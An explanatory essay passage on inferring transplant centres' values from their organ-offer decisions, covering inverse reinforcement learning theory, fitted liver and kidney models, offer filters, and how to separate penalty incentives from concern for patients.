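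For softmax decision-makers the answer is more encouraging. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that choices determine the reward except for two kinds of change. One of them is potential shaping. Take any function Φ that gives a number to each situation, and replace the reward r with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β Σ p(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′)

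The modified reward adds Φ(s) for the current situation and subtracts the discounted Φ of the next one. Over a sequence of decisions, each subtracted term cancels the Φ added at the next step, leaving only Φ(s) for the starting situation. This shifts the value of every action there by the same amount, so the differences between actions do not change.

For example, suppose a patient receives an identical offer every month until the centre accepts, with β = 0.9 and no risk of death. One centre values accepting at 5 and declining at 0. Setting Φ to 2 while the patient waits and to 0 after the transplant gives a second centre, which values accepting at 7 and each decline at 0.2. The second centre values the transplant more, but it also gains slightly from each decline, perhaps because its staff get an undisturbed night. Both centres accept 44% of the time, so we could not tell them apart from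 any record of their decisions.

The other change, which Skalse and Abate call S′-redistribution, concerns outcomes. Suppose a kidney has a 10% chance of failing. A centre that counts success as 10 and failure as −40 expects 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5. A centre that counts success as 6 and failure as −4 also expects 5. The two centres would respond identically to such offers, even though one counts failure as ten times worse than the other does.

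*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar theorem for situations described by continuous quantities, and adds that the reward can take any value for choices that never occur. If a centre's advance requirements screen out every donor over 60, for example, its answers don't show how it values those donors. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the rewards that fit a given pattern of behaviour. The simplest is the logarithm of the observed probabilities. For the centre that accepts 27% of the time, that means −1.31 for accepting and −0.31 for declining. This reward fits perfectly because it only restates how often the centre accepts and declines.

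The ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Skalse and Abate show that all rewards that fit a softmax decision-maker rank all policies in the same order. *Efficient Inference* also proves that the logarithm of the observed probabilities gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. Value here is measured by the standard that produced the decisions, so if a centre feared a penalty, that fear also affects the ranking.

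The guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. If the waiting patient in the example has a one-in-nine chance of dying before the next offer, and death counts as zero, the first centre's acceptance rate rises from 44% to 66% and the second's rises to 72%. If the kidneys' failure rate doubles to 20%, accepting has an expected value of 0 for the centre more averse to failure and 4 for the other.

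Skalse and Abate prove that the gap can be as large as their measure allows, however small the change in the environment. Setting Φ to 1,000 in the waiting example, an extreme case, makes accepting worth 1,005 and each decline worth 100, and the centre still accepts 44% of the time. With a one-in-ninety chance of death between offers, a centre with this reward would accept almost always, while one with the original reward would accept 47% of the time. No reasonable analyst would propose such an extreme reward, so the theorem is more a warning about the limits of what the data can rule out than a prediction of how badly a typical study will fail.

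These theorems don't address the difference between the penalty and patient accounts. The two accounts have exactly the same total reward but disagree about what it consists of, so they don't differ by potential shaping or S′-redistribution. An analyst who removed all the ambiguity the theorems describe would know the total reward, but still could not forecast what happens when the regulator abolishes one part of it.

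### When the model of the decision-maker is wrong

The results so far assume that choices follow the softmax rule, but real people's choices don't. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how wrong the assumed rule can be before the analyst infers the wrong reward. Their stricter standard for a correct inference requires the inferred reward to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. The looser standard requires only that both rewards have the same best policies.

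Assuming that experts always act optimally leaves no room for error under either standard. The basic softmax model meets the looser standard whenever the expert's most likely action is the best one and every action has some chance of being chosen, even if the actual probabilities are far from softmax. To meet the stricter standard, the model can be wrong only about how random the expert's choices are.

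If a centre usually responds to an organ offer with the answer that is better by its own values, the analyst can identify that answer even if they are wrong about exactly how the centre's responses are inconsistent.

In all the standard models, a wrong assumption about how situations develop, or about how much the expert discounts the future, leads to wrong estimates of the expert's values. The surgeon in the earlier example who was optimistic about future kidneys valued waiting at 6 and today's transplant at 5. If the analyst assumes the chances are lower and values waiting at 4, the same R of −1 implies that the transplant is worth only 3, and the analyst mistakes the surgeon's optimism about future offers for a low opinion of this kidney.

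In 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that small mistakes of this kind would have small effects. In a later paper, they found that this is not guaranteed. Even a tiny error in the discount can leave the inferred reward about 0.5 from the truth, on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible distance between two rewards. They describe rewards that far apart as nearly unrelated, and concluded that people should be cautious about using IRL to learn preferences.

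These results are worst cases over all conceivable rewards, and the 2023 paper acknowledges that some of them may not hold if the analyst can restrict the candidate rewards. Analysts of organ offers do restrict them, usually to weighted sums of a few dozen features. This helps only if the restriction is roughly true, and a weighted sum with no term for the centre's rating rules out the problem by assuming that the rating doesn't influence decisions.

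### Can simplicity settle it?

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that we can't infer preferences by choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do when several theories fit.

One model splits a person into a reward R, which represents what they want, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes all their mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R), and must infer both R and p from it. With no assumptions about the planner, any reward fits any behaviour, because some planner always turns one into the other. An observer who picks a reward that fits and acts on it may do at least half as badly as the worst possible outcome.

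Simplicity ought to help, because most of those planners are absurdly contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Three silly pairs turn out to be very short. Applied to a centre that declines risky kidneys, they are:

- The centre wants nothing, and its planner produces these answers whatever the reward.
- The centre wants to give exactly these answers, and succeeds.
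- The centre wants to avoid giving these answers, and its planner always picks the worst action available.

Each of these planner-reward pairs needs only a description of the behaviour plus a line or two of code. No pair that fits the behaviour can be much shorter, because any program that produces such a pair can also produce the behaviour by running the planner on the reward.

They add a fourth, more troubling case. Most people would accept the explanation that, say, the centre wants its patients to live but overestimates some risks. Another explanation reverses both the reward and the planner: the centre wants its patients to die, but it pursues the opposite of whatever it wants. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and the program is longer by about two minus signs.

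Armstrong and Mindermann's argument requires the sensible explanation to be more complicated than the silly ones, which they offer as a conjecture. A full account of human irrationality would have to specify, for example, why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and in thousands of years of trying, no one has found a simple way to separate wants from errors.

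Critics of the conjecture argue that a sensible explanation can be very complicated and still be the shortest program that generates the behaviour, since the behaviour is complicated too. They also object that the argument proves too much, because a physicist could "explain" the universe with a law that lists everything that happens, yet nobody concludes from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

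*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, answers the comparison with physics. If two physical theories always make the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use. Two accounts of someone's preferences can also make the same predictions, but a machine trying to satisfy those preferences would act very differently depending on which account it had.

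The critics seem right that the conjecture is weakly supported. But their objection does not rule out the reversed explanation, which is only slightly longer than the sensible one even if the sensible one is the shortest of all. A standard simplicity rule halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program. If the two minus signs add five bits, the reversed explanation would be one thirty-second as probable as the sensible one, which is uncomfortably high for the idea that a machine should harm patients.

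Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs, not learned from watching behaviour, about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Some of these are easy to accept in transplantation. Everyone can agree that surgeons don't want their patients to die, and the softmax rule already includes the assumption that people tend to choose what they value more, which excludes the reversed planner.

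It is harder to agree on how much of a centre's caution is for the patient. Choosing the simplest explanation does not settle this, because explaining the caution by penalties alone or by concern for the patient alone takes one weight in either case. If anything, it would favour either of these explanations over a mixture, which needs two weights and is probably closer to the truth.

### Omitted payoffs

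The effect of omitting a payoff such as the penalty on the inferred reward depends on whether that payoff correlates with a variable the analyst recorded.

If it does, the recorded feature takes the blame. Fear of the penalty rises with a kidney's risk, so in the example the weight on risk absorbed it completely. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. In an ordinary linear regression, the fitted weight on a feature is

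fitted weight = true weight + (effect of the omitted payoff × how much that payoff rises with the feature)

An omitted payoff unrelated to anything in the data looks like inconsistency instead. Suppose that accepting a certain kind of kidney is worth 1, but in half of all months the centre is near a regulator's threshold and accepting also carries a penalty of 4. The centre accepts 73% of these kidneys in safe months and 5% in dangerous ones. An analyst who doesn't know which months are which sees 39% acceptance and infers an R of −0.45. The centre then appears mildly reluctant and rather erratic, although it is quite decisive, willing in some months and very unwilling in others.

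*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) studies a closely related problem, in which experts saw something that the dataset lacks. In the paper's example, doctors give Treatment A to the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure and Treatment B to everyone else. If nobody recorded blood pressure, ordinary IRL would rate B as better and treat a quarter of the decisions as mistakes. An analyst who trusts the doctors would conclude instead that the data are incomplete.

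Benac and colleagues assume the doctors choose well and estimate how much information is missing from the recorded data. Their method first fits one reward to everybody's decisions using only that data. It then freezes this reward and looks for the smallest adjustments, made separately for each patient or episode, that would make the doctors' actions look nearly optimal. The total size of the adjustments is a measure of the missing information.

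The tests used problems where the missing information was known. In a simple navigation task, a hidden fact determined whether an agent turned left or right at one point. Ordinary IRL predicted 68% of the moves there, and the adjusted version predicted nearly all of them. The adjustments averaged 1.2 with one hidden fact and 2.7 with two independent ones. When one hidden fact controlled two turns, their size stayed about the same, at 1.1, as expected if the method measures missing information rather than the number of decisions affected.

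They also used a simulator of chemotherapy for brain tumours, in which an expert decides each month whether to treat. The adjustments grew from 0.54 to 0.91 and then to 1.65 as they hid more of the patient's condition from the analyst.

Their real data came from intensive care, where clinicians treat low blood pressure with fluids, drugs, both or neither.

| What the analyst sees | Decisions matched by ordinary IRL | Decisions matched after adjustment | Size of adjustment |
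|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 55% | 90% | 13.7 |
| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55% | 91% | 13.6 |
| All 14 recorded measurements and time | 63% | 89% | 5.6 |

The jump to about 90% is unimpressive in itself, because the method has 120 adjustable numbers for each patient's stay. The size of the adjustment, in the last column, is more informative. Adding measurements that hardly matter leaves it almost unchanged, while adding the useful ones cuts it by more than half. It remains well above zero with all the measurements included, which suggests clinicians respond to things the hospital's database doesn't hold. Some of the remainder could also be inconsistency in their decisions, since the method counts every departure from the shared reward as missing information.

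The method would be useful for organ offers, but it has two limitations. It cannot identify what kind of factor is missing. A patient's fever and a centre's bad quarter would both appear as an adjustment towards declining, though one is a medical reason and the other an institutional incentive. It also cannot detect caution that all centres share, because the first stage includes that caution in the shared reward. The penalty account would then get a perfect score, and nothing would appear to be missing.

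### When the ambiguity matters

The ambiguity does not affect forecasts made under the present rules. *Efficient Inference* shows that the same is true after some rule changes. If an option is removed, the analyst can still predict how the same decision-maker would choose among the rest, provided that the rewards, the discount factor and the way situations develop stay the same.

"The present rules" has to include more than the regulator's threshold, because a change in the supply of organs can make a forecast wrong even if the official rules stay the same. Using the forecast may also change the conditions it depends on. If OPOs skip centres that a model predicts will refuse, those centres will receive fewer offers, and their patients will lose more from each refusal than they did in the data.

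A regulator deciding whether to abolish the penalty does need to resolve the ambiguity, because the record in the example is equally consistent with acceptance staying at 27% and with acceptance rising to 73%.

The stakes are higher for a machine that acts on the inferred reward, because it would normally choose the better action every time instead of imitating the centre's inconsistency. With an R of −1, it would decline every kidney with an excess risk of 0.2. If the penalty account is right and the regulator abolishes the penalty, R becomes 1, and a machine that pursued what the clinicians want would accept all of those kidneys.

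## Reward models fitted to real organ offers

The log-odds of acceptance show only the combined effect of a centre's motives, and a fitted model can attribute that effect only to the features it contains. In 2021 and 2022, Mihaela van der Schaar of the University of Cambridge and several co-authors published four models that infer priorities from American liver transplant records. The features in these models describe patients, donors and livers, but not how regulators rate the centre.

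### A set of weights for each patient

*Closing the loop in medical decision support by understanding clinical decision-making* (Qin, Imrie and colleagues, 2021) presents iTransplant, a model fitted to 190,525 liver offers that ten centres received between 2003 and 2020.

The model starts from twenty criteria that a clinician would recognise. Most concern the donor or the liver, such as the donor's age, the amount of fat in the liver, hepatitis infections, and whether the liver is local or comes from further away. Two concern the patient's urgency. One is the MELD score (Model for End-stage Liver Disease), which estimates the risk of dying within three months, and the other is a version of it that adds blood sodium. The probability of acceptance follows the softmax rule, with

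R = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + w₂₀m₂₀

where each m is the value of one criterion for this offer and each w is its weight. In ordinary logistic regression the weights are the same for everybody. In iTransplant, a neural network reads the patient's characteristics and produces a separate set of weights for that patient, so donor age can count heavily for one person and hardly at all for another. A clinician can inspect the twenty weights, although the network that produced them remains opaque.

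Qin and colleagues interpret the weighted sum as the reward of accepting. They set the reward of declining to zero and assume that clinicians judge each offer without considering what may come later. They point out that under these assumptions, a standard form of IRL reduces to logistic regression. Inferring a reward is then the same calculation as predicting an acceptance, so calling the result a reward changes how it is interpreted without adding information.

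The clinicians consulted for the paper thought it reasonable to judge each offer on its own, but this assumption affects how to read the weights. In one group of patients, 62% had liver cancer and a low MELD score. The weights for this group were more favourable to livers from elsewhere in the region than those for a group with hardly any such patients. The paper's explanation is that these patients cope better with a liver that has spent longer on ice. But if they seldom reach the top of the list for a local liver, their surgeons might accept a regional one because they expect nothing better soon. Because the model ignores future offers, its weights are consistent with either explanation.

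The usual score for such predictions is the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen accepted offer above a randomly chosen declined one. Guessing scores 0.5. iTransplant scored 0.895, against 0.794 for plain logistic regression and 0.899 for a hard-to-interpret neural network. The comparison with plain regression is somewhat unfair, because it used only the twenty criteria, whereas iTransplant also used the patient's other characteristics. Another simple linear method that used those characteristics scored 0.875, so most of the improvement over plain regression seems to come from the additional patient data.

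A high AUC also shows only that the model ranks offers roughly correctly. Reading rewards from the model requires accurate probabilities, because the reward is the log-odds. Log-likelihood measures how well the probabilities fit the actual decisions, with values closer to zero being better. iTransplant scored −0.396, worse than the −0.271 scored by a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees.

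iTransplant did much better on a test of whether its explanations can be trusted. If donor age has a negative weight, making the donor older should lower the predicted chance of acceptance. The team made small changes to 200 offers and found that the prediction moved in the direction the weight implied 85% of the time. A popular technique for explaining opaque networks managed 47%, no better than tossing a coin.

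The team excluded refusals that centres attributed to practical problems, such as an unavailable surgeon or a heavy workload, and kept those attributed to reasons like the donor's age or the organ's quality. This makes sense for a study of clinical criteria, but it does not remove refusals meant to protect a centre's rating. A centre that declined a liver to protect its rating would be unlikely to record that reason and could easily cite the donor's age instead.

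### One liver, two centres

Qin and colleagues studied differences between hospitals by fitting a separate model to each of two centres, A and B, which had similar acceptance rates and numbers of offers. They then ran both models on offers that centre A had received. The models' average predicted chances of acceptance differed by only 0.005, but their predictions for individual offers typically differed by 0.11.

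They singled out one offer on which the models disagreed far more than usual. The patient was 38 years old with a MELD score of 39, which is close to the top of the scale. The donor was 53, with a reassuringly low result of 22 on the AST test, a blood test on which high values suggest damage to the liver. Centre A accepted the liver. Its model had put the chance of acceptance at 0.72, while centre B's model put it at 0.21. In log-odds, this gives

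R for A = ln(0.72/0.28) = 0.94

R for B = ln(0.21/0.79) = −1.32

so the centres are about 2.3 apart on the reward scale.

The team then changed the donor's age and AST result in the models while keeping everything else fixed. At centre B, the predicted chance of acceptance was high for a young donor and fell steadily as the donor got older. At centre A, it barely changed until the donor was past 30. Poor AST results also lowered the predicted chance of acceptance less at centre A than at centre B.

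This clearly describes how the centres differ, and a clinician at B might find it useful, but it doesn't explain why they differ. Surgeons at B may have had poor results with older livers, or may believe, rightly or wrongly, that such livers do badly in young patients. They may also have lost several patients recently and be worried about their rating. They are less likely to be waiting for a better liver, since a patient with a MELD score of 39 may not survive long. Any of these reasons would give B's model a negative weight on donor age.

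None of the twenty criteria records the centre's recent deaths, its observed-to-expected ratio, or how close it is to a regulator's threshold. The offers also span 17 years, during which Medicare introduced its survival rule, relaxed it and dropped it for established centres. If centre B was in danger of a penalty for some of those years, its weight on donor age is an average over the years with that risk and the years without it.

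The figure of 0.21 is also an extrapolation. Centre B never answered this offer, and its model had learned only from B's own patients.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that some decisions probably depended on factors outside their data, and they suggest that future work add "contextual information concerning unit activity and outcomes". This looks feasible, since Ng did something similar for kidney centres. However, any constant caution on B's part would still be part of its weight on donor age.

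### Weights that change over time

The inverse contextual bandits model of Hüyük and colleagues addresses a different question: how did priorities in liver allocation change between 1995 and 2020? It treats each available liver as a choice among several patients. The reward for choosing a patient is a weighted sum of eight features, including age, weight difference, and whether the patient is on dialysis or life support. The chance of choosing patient a for the liver that arrives at time t is

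P(a) = exp(α wₜ·x(a)) / Σ exp(α wₜ·x(b))

where x(a) lists the patient's features, wₜ holds the weights at that time, α sets how consistent the choices are, and the sum runs over all the patients considered.

A single choice gives almost no information about eight weights. The model therefore assumes that the priorities behind the choices drift gradually, by a small random change at each step, so that each decision also helps estimate the weights for decisions made around the same time. The fitting procedure starts with an initial guess at the path of the priorities. For each decision, it then draws weights that fit both the path and the patient who was chosen. It draws a new smooth path through those weights and repeats the two steps many times. The estimate is the average of the paths.

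The team tested this on simulated decision-makers whose true weights they knew. When one switched priorities abruptly halfway through, the average error was 0.150, compared with 0.262 for an ordinary method that assumes fixed weights.

In the real data, the most striking changes involved two blood tests: INR, which measures how slowly blood clots, and creatinine, which rises when the kidneys fail. INR was the least important feature in 2000. Both then gained weight, lost some towards the end of the decade, and rose again from 2015. These tests are the two most heavily weighted parts of the MELD score, which entered the allocation rule in 2002:

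MELD = 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + a constant

Hüyük and colleagues take the match as confirmation that the method works, since the program had no information about the history. They attribute the later fall to the growing use of exception points, which give extra priority for conditions such as liver cancer that the blood tests miss. They attribute the rise after 2015 to a new cap on those points.

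The result has another possible explanation, because the data record who received each liver but not who was offered it or which centres declined. The team sampled 2,500 livers and compared each recipient with two other people who were waiting at the time. Since 2002, the matching software has used MELD to determine who is offered a liver first. Recipients would therefore tend to have high INR and creatinine even if surgeons ignored both.

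An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 patients are waiting, the software ranks them by MELD, and every surgeon accepts 30% of livers at random. The recipient's average position on the list is then between third and fourth. If an analyst compares the recipient with two other patients picked at random from the list, the recipient has the highest MELD score of the three about 95% of the time. The analyst would infer a strong preference for high MELD scores, although the surgeons chose at random.

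Suppose the same surgeons had worked under the older rule, which relied mainly on waiting time. Their recipients would have stood out for their waiting time, which is not among the eight features, rather than for their INR. When the rule changed, the inferred weight on INR would have jumped even though the surgeons' preferences had stayed the same.

The later turning points also fit this reading, because exception points and the cap on them changed the ranking. Clinicians play some part in this, though, since they apply for the exceptions. Neither reading easily explains bilirubin, which entered the ranking with the other tests in 2002 but gained no weight in the model until 2008. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that bilirubin mattered less because it counts for less in the score. The delay could also be chance, since 2,500 livers over 25 years is only about 100 a year.

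The paper comes close to accepting the second reading. An appendix explains that the model uses medical features instead of survival because scores based on such features drive real allocation decisions. The paper's conclusion also warns that the method "does not claim to identify the real intentions of an agent". That warning concerns the gap between what people do and what they privately want. The MELD finding has a more basic problem, because software may have done much of the choosing.

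The finding can still help a policy-maker check whether a new rule changed who gets livers, but it is weak evidence about clinicians' priorities. Inferring those priorities requires comparing accepted with declined offers, as Qin and colleagues did. They found that a higher MELD score made acceptance more likely at centre A, so surgeons there seem to have responded to urgency themselves.

### Memory, need and benefit

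Chan, Curth and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inverse Online Learning*, also studied answers to liver offers. Their model uses a neural network to keep a summary of past offers, the centre's answers, and how long the patients survived. The network updates this summary after each offer, and the summary sets the weights for the next one. The model predicted held-out decisions with an AUC of 0.824, slightly better than the 0.803 of a deep network that kept no such summary. In the policy the model inferred for the centre, MELD was the main consideration when the score was new and became less important over the years. Chan and colleagues suggest that clinicians grew less willing to rely on a single number.

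The model assumes that clinicians always choose what they believe will give the patient the best outcome. The paper acknowledges that nobody can test this assumption but calls it very reasonable, because violating it "would imply malicious intent". That claim is too strong, since a surgeon who declines a liver to keep a programme open for future patients is not acting in the current patient's interest but is hardly malicious.

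The assumption also affects how the model treats deaths. Ng found that kidney centres accepted fewer offers as their death ratios approached Medicare's threshold. If a liver centre did the same, the model's memory would include those deaths, and the centre's new caution would appear as a belief that transplants had become less beneficial. Chan and colleagues caution that they offer only "one plausible explanation" of the behaviour.

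The fourth model uses a lexicographic reward, in which a second aim matters only when the options are nearly equal on the first, much as a dictionary compares second letters only when the first letters match. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, applied this model to 3,942 livers that became available in 2019. They measured need by how long a patient would survive without a transplant, and benefit by how many days the transplant would add.

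The first inferred reward depended almost entirely on need, with a weight of 0.0139 per day, and differences in this reward below 0.894 counted as negligible. That threshold corresponds to a difference in need of about 64 days (0.894 / 0.0139). Once one patient's need exceeded another's by more than that, almost no difference in benefit could make up for it. An ordinary single reward fitted to the same data missed this threshold because, under it, a large enough benefit could outweigh any difference in need.

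Here the authors attribute the preferences to the allocation policy, which offers livers according to need, and add that clinicians may then decline an offer and wait for a more beneficial one. This is a sensible reading of records that show only who received each liver, and it applies equally well to the MELD finding. But the idea that clinicians wait for better offers is in tension with iTransplant, which has two of the same authors and assumes that clinicians judge each offer without regard to later ones.

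### Models from 2025 and 2026

More recent projects have mostly used past acceptances for forecasting, or have drawn values from other sources. The heart simulator in *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation* predicts acceptance from 100 features, with an AUC of 0.895. In its simulations, patients gain considerably more years of life when centres decline fewer hearts. The paper notes that this raises questions about individual programmes' incentives, but the simulator does not model those incentives.

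*The ETKidney simulator* (2025), which models kidney allocation in the European network Eurotransplant, comes closer to separating the centre's effect on a decision from the patient's. It first predicts whether a centre would accept the kidney for anyone, and then whether it would accept it for a particular patient. Its statistical model also includes a term for lasting differences between centres. An analyst could use such a term to measure how cautious a centre generally is, but not to explain why. A constant term would also miss caution that changes with the centre's rating.

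Two heart transplant projects avoid learning values from clinicians' answers. *Learning Potentials for Dynamic Matching and Application to Heart Transplantation* (2026) trains its allocation model to imitate an "oracle", a computed source of good matches. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) asks people which results they want a policy to produce.

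Researchers in other areas of medicine have also become wary of assuming that clinicians act nearly optimally. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) notes that classical IRL makes this assumption, and lists institutional protocols among the reasons clinical practice often falls short of it.

### Filters that learn from refusals

Meanwhile, simpler tools that learn from past acceptances have gone into daily use. An offer filter automatically removes a centre from consideration for kidneys it is unlikely to accept. The software finds candidates for filtering by growing a decision tree, which splits past offers by donor characteristics until it finds groups that the centre always refused. When OPTN (2022) considered making some filters mandatory, it proposed these conditions for a group of kidneys:

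- the offers came from the past two years;
- some centre eventually accepted the kidneys;
- the group included at least 20 donors;
- the centre in question accepted none of them.

The second condition is reasonable, since refusing a kidney that nobody wanted reveals little about a particular centre. But it means that a model fitted to the filtered offers learns only from organs that another centre thought worth accepting.

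Twenty donors is a small sample. A centre that would accept 5% of some kind of kidney has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of accepting none from 20 donors, and a centre that would accept 10% has a 12% chance. The decision tree also searches many possible groups, which makes it more likely to find one that the centre refused by chance.

The filters became available to all kidney programmes in January 2022, and UNOS's *Three studies examine offer acceptance practices* reports that 128 programmes had switched on at least one by April 2023. The filters removed an average of 48.9% of a programme's offers, or about 11.2 million in total. Staff no longer had to read and answer those offers, often at night, and other centres could receive offers for those kidneys sooner.

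According to OPTN's *Optimizing Usage of Kidney Offer Filters*, the share of recovered kidneys that went unused fell from 26.7% before the filters to 25.5% afterwards. This is encouraging, but the comparison had no control group, so other changes in transplantation may have contributed.

In June 2023 the network's board decided to turn offer filters on by default at adult kidney programmes. Under OPTN's *Optimizing Usage of Offer Filters* (2023), the system generates each programme's filters from its previous acceptances and reapplies them every six months. A programme can change its filters or opt out. The board left the start date open until the software was ready.

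### Predicting the next acceptance

A more flexible tool would estimate the chance of acceptance for each offer, but this is hard because acceptances are so rare. *Predictive Models for Kidney Offer Acceptance* reports an AUC of 0.832 for a basic logistic regression and calls it deceptively high. If centres accepted 50 of 10,000 offers, a model that correctly flagged 80% of the acceptances and wrongly flagged 20% of the refusals would flag 40 acceptances and 1,990 refusals. Only about 2% of the flagged offers would be acceptances.

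The basic model's average precision, a score that reflects this problem, was only 0.0645 out of 1. A stronger machine-learning method raised it to 0.0907, and adding transport information, such as the distance from the hospital to the nearest airport, raised it to 0.0940. The authors concluded that even their best model was not ready for clinical use. The improvement from transport data suggests that an inferred reward for accepting a kidney will include some logistics.

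Some of the unpredictability comes from the clinicians. In a 2022 UNOS simulation, 57 kidney surgeons and kidney specialists received two offers twice, a week apart, with only the names changed. For each offer, about 20% changed their answer. Someone with an 89% or 11% chance of accepting an offer would change their answer about that often (2 × 0.89 × 0.11 = 0.20). This supports the softmax rule's assumption that the same person may answer identical offers differently, and it limits how well any model can predict a single answer.

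Predictions can also speed up allocation without excluding anyone. *Predicting offer burden to optimize batch sizes in simultaneously expiring kidney offers* (Berry, Görgülü and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many offers a kidney will need before a centre accepts it. An OPO could then send that many offers at once, with a shared deadline. An editorial, *Enhancing kidney transplant outcomes through machine learning innovations*, reports that this could cut the time to place a kidney from 17.4 hours to 1.6. That is a projection, and centres might respond differently if they received many more simultaneous offers. A wrong estimate would only make a batch too large or too small, whereas a wrong filter stops a patient's centre from seeing the kidney.

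### When a filter outlasts its reason

Suppose a centre near a regulator's threshold accepts 5% of some class of kidneys, but would accept 73% if it faced no penalty. After offers from 20 donors, there is a 36% chance that it has accepted none, in which case the system may create a filter. If the regulator then abolishes the penalty, an unfiltered centre would soon begin accepting these kidneys, and its record would show the change. But if the filter is in place, the kidneys never reach the centre, so its record shows no acceptances and seems to confirm that the filter was right.

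Whether the filter persists depends on whether the six-monthly update counts the kidneys that the filter withheld as refusals. If it does, the filter can renew itself indefinitely. If it doesn't, and the system uses only the last two years of data, the old refusals will eventually drop out and the filter should lapse. The same choice matters when a centre becomes less cautious for other reasons, such as hiring a surgeon with more experience of difficult kidneys.

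The network's committees were aware of the problem. The 2022 plan for mandatory filters included developing a way for centres "to demonstrate change in behavior". At a March 2023 meeting, UNOS staff noted that a new hire might change a small programme's behaviour within a few offers, long before the programme had received enough offers to update its filters (OPTN, 2023). Under the default system, the centre can remove the filter itself. The tool also lists the kidneys that were filtered out for a centre but later transplanted by other hospitals. This is probably the best safeguard, if somebody at the centre looks at the list and has time to act on it.

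There is good reason to think that filters could preserve caution caused by a penalty, but the published evaluations do not show whether they have. OPTN (2022) describes an early pilot that counted how many of the offers centres had accepted would have been blocked by the proposed filters. This count is a good way to detect filters that conflict with a centre's current practice. But if fear of a penalty had led the centre to refuse every kidney in some group, a filter on that group would pass the check because it would have blocked no accepted offers.

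OPTN also reports that programmes using filters did not have lower acceptance rates, but a filter that removes only offers a centre would refuse should raise that centre's rate. Suppose a centre accepts 10 of 1,000 offers, a rate of 1%. If a filter removes 490 offers that the centre would have refused, the centre now accepts 10 of 510, and its rate should nearly double. A rate that stayed at 1% would mean that the centre had lost about half its acceptances. To find out whether filters block offers that centres would now accept, the network could let a random tenth of the filtered offers through and see how many the centres accept, especially after regulators change how they rate centres.

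Comparing a model's rules with medical research is another way to look for outdated caution. Pollack and colleagues did this with an AI agent, which reviewed 113 rules from their program for bypassing the queue. It recommended keeping 62, sending 43 to doctors for interpretation, and considering the opposite action for eight. Six of the eight concerned donors with acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that often shows up as high creatinine.

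One rule covers kidneys that score well on the standard donor index but come from donors with very high creatinine. Judging by past offers, the chance that somebody accepts such a kidney within the first 100 offers is between 16% and 53%, so the program recommends bypassing the normal sequence. The agent proposed keeping these kidneys in the sequence, citing studies in which transplanted kidneys with this kind of injury did not necessarily fail sooner.

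The studies give surgeons a good reason to accept more of these kidneys. But the rule predicts what surgeons will do, and new research doesn't make that prediction wrong until they act on it. If the OPO reversed the rule while centres kept refusing these kidneys, more of them might go unused.

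## Separating incentives from values by comparing different rules

The weight a centre gives to risk combines concern for the patient with fear of the penalty, and an analyst can estimate only the total from decisions made under a single rule. If the same surgeons have also decided on offers under a weaker penalty, the analyst can see how much less weight they gave to risk under that rule.

### One centre, two rules

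Write the weight on risk as w + λp. Here p is the strength of the penalty, λ is the caution that each unit of penalty adds, and w is the weight that would remain with no penalty at all. The centre's answers follow

log-odds of acceptance = benefit − (w + λp) × excess risk

where excess risk is, as before, how much likelier a kidney is to fail within a year than a typical one. Fitting this model separately under two rules of strength p₁ and p₂ gives two weights, W₁ and W₂. If w is the same under both rules, subtracting one weight from the other removes it:

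λ = (W₁ − W₂) / (p₁ − p₂)

w = W₁ − λp₁

Suppose p is 1 under the old rule and 0 after its repeal, and the benefit is 1 throughout. The centre accepts 27% of kidneys with an excess risk of 0.2 before the repeal and 55% of them afterwards. The log-odds rise from −1 to 0.2, so the weight falls from 10 to 4. By this comparison, the penalty accounts for 6 of the original 10, and everything else accounts for the remaining 4.

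The record after the repeal shows how centres behave without the penalty, so that question doesn't require this arithmetic. Separating w from λp is useful for predicting behaviour under a rule that nobody has tried. At half the old strength, for example, the weight should be 4 + 6 × 0.5 = 7, and the centre should accept 40% of the same kidneys. The separation is also useful for building a machine that is designed to optimize for w and ignore λp.

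A third rule would test the model. If the weight at half strength turned out to be 9, then either caution doesn't rise in proportion to the penalty or the analyst has misjudged what half strength is. The looser threshold that Medicare used from 2016 until the repeal is a possible middle case, but it is hard to place on a scale from 0 to 1.

The analyst should also check whether the centre has just become more erratic. In a softmax model, less consistent answers shrink every weight, including weights on factors the penalty shouldn't affect, such as the distance the kidney has to travel. In the example, the weight on benefit stays at 1 while the weight on risk falls, so inconsistency can't explain the change.

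### What the remaining 4 may contain

Besides the surgeons' values, w contains any other influence on their decisions that the repeal left unchanged. Staff may mistakenly believe that risky kidneys fail more often than they do, or may keep refusing a class of kidneys out of habit. A patient with a poorly working kidney may need a longer stay that the hospital has to pay for. The repeal of Medicare's test also left published results and private insurers' standards in place.

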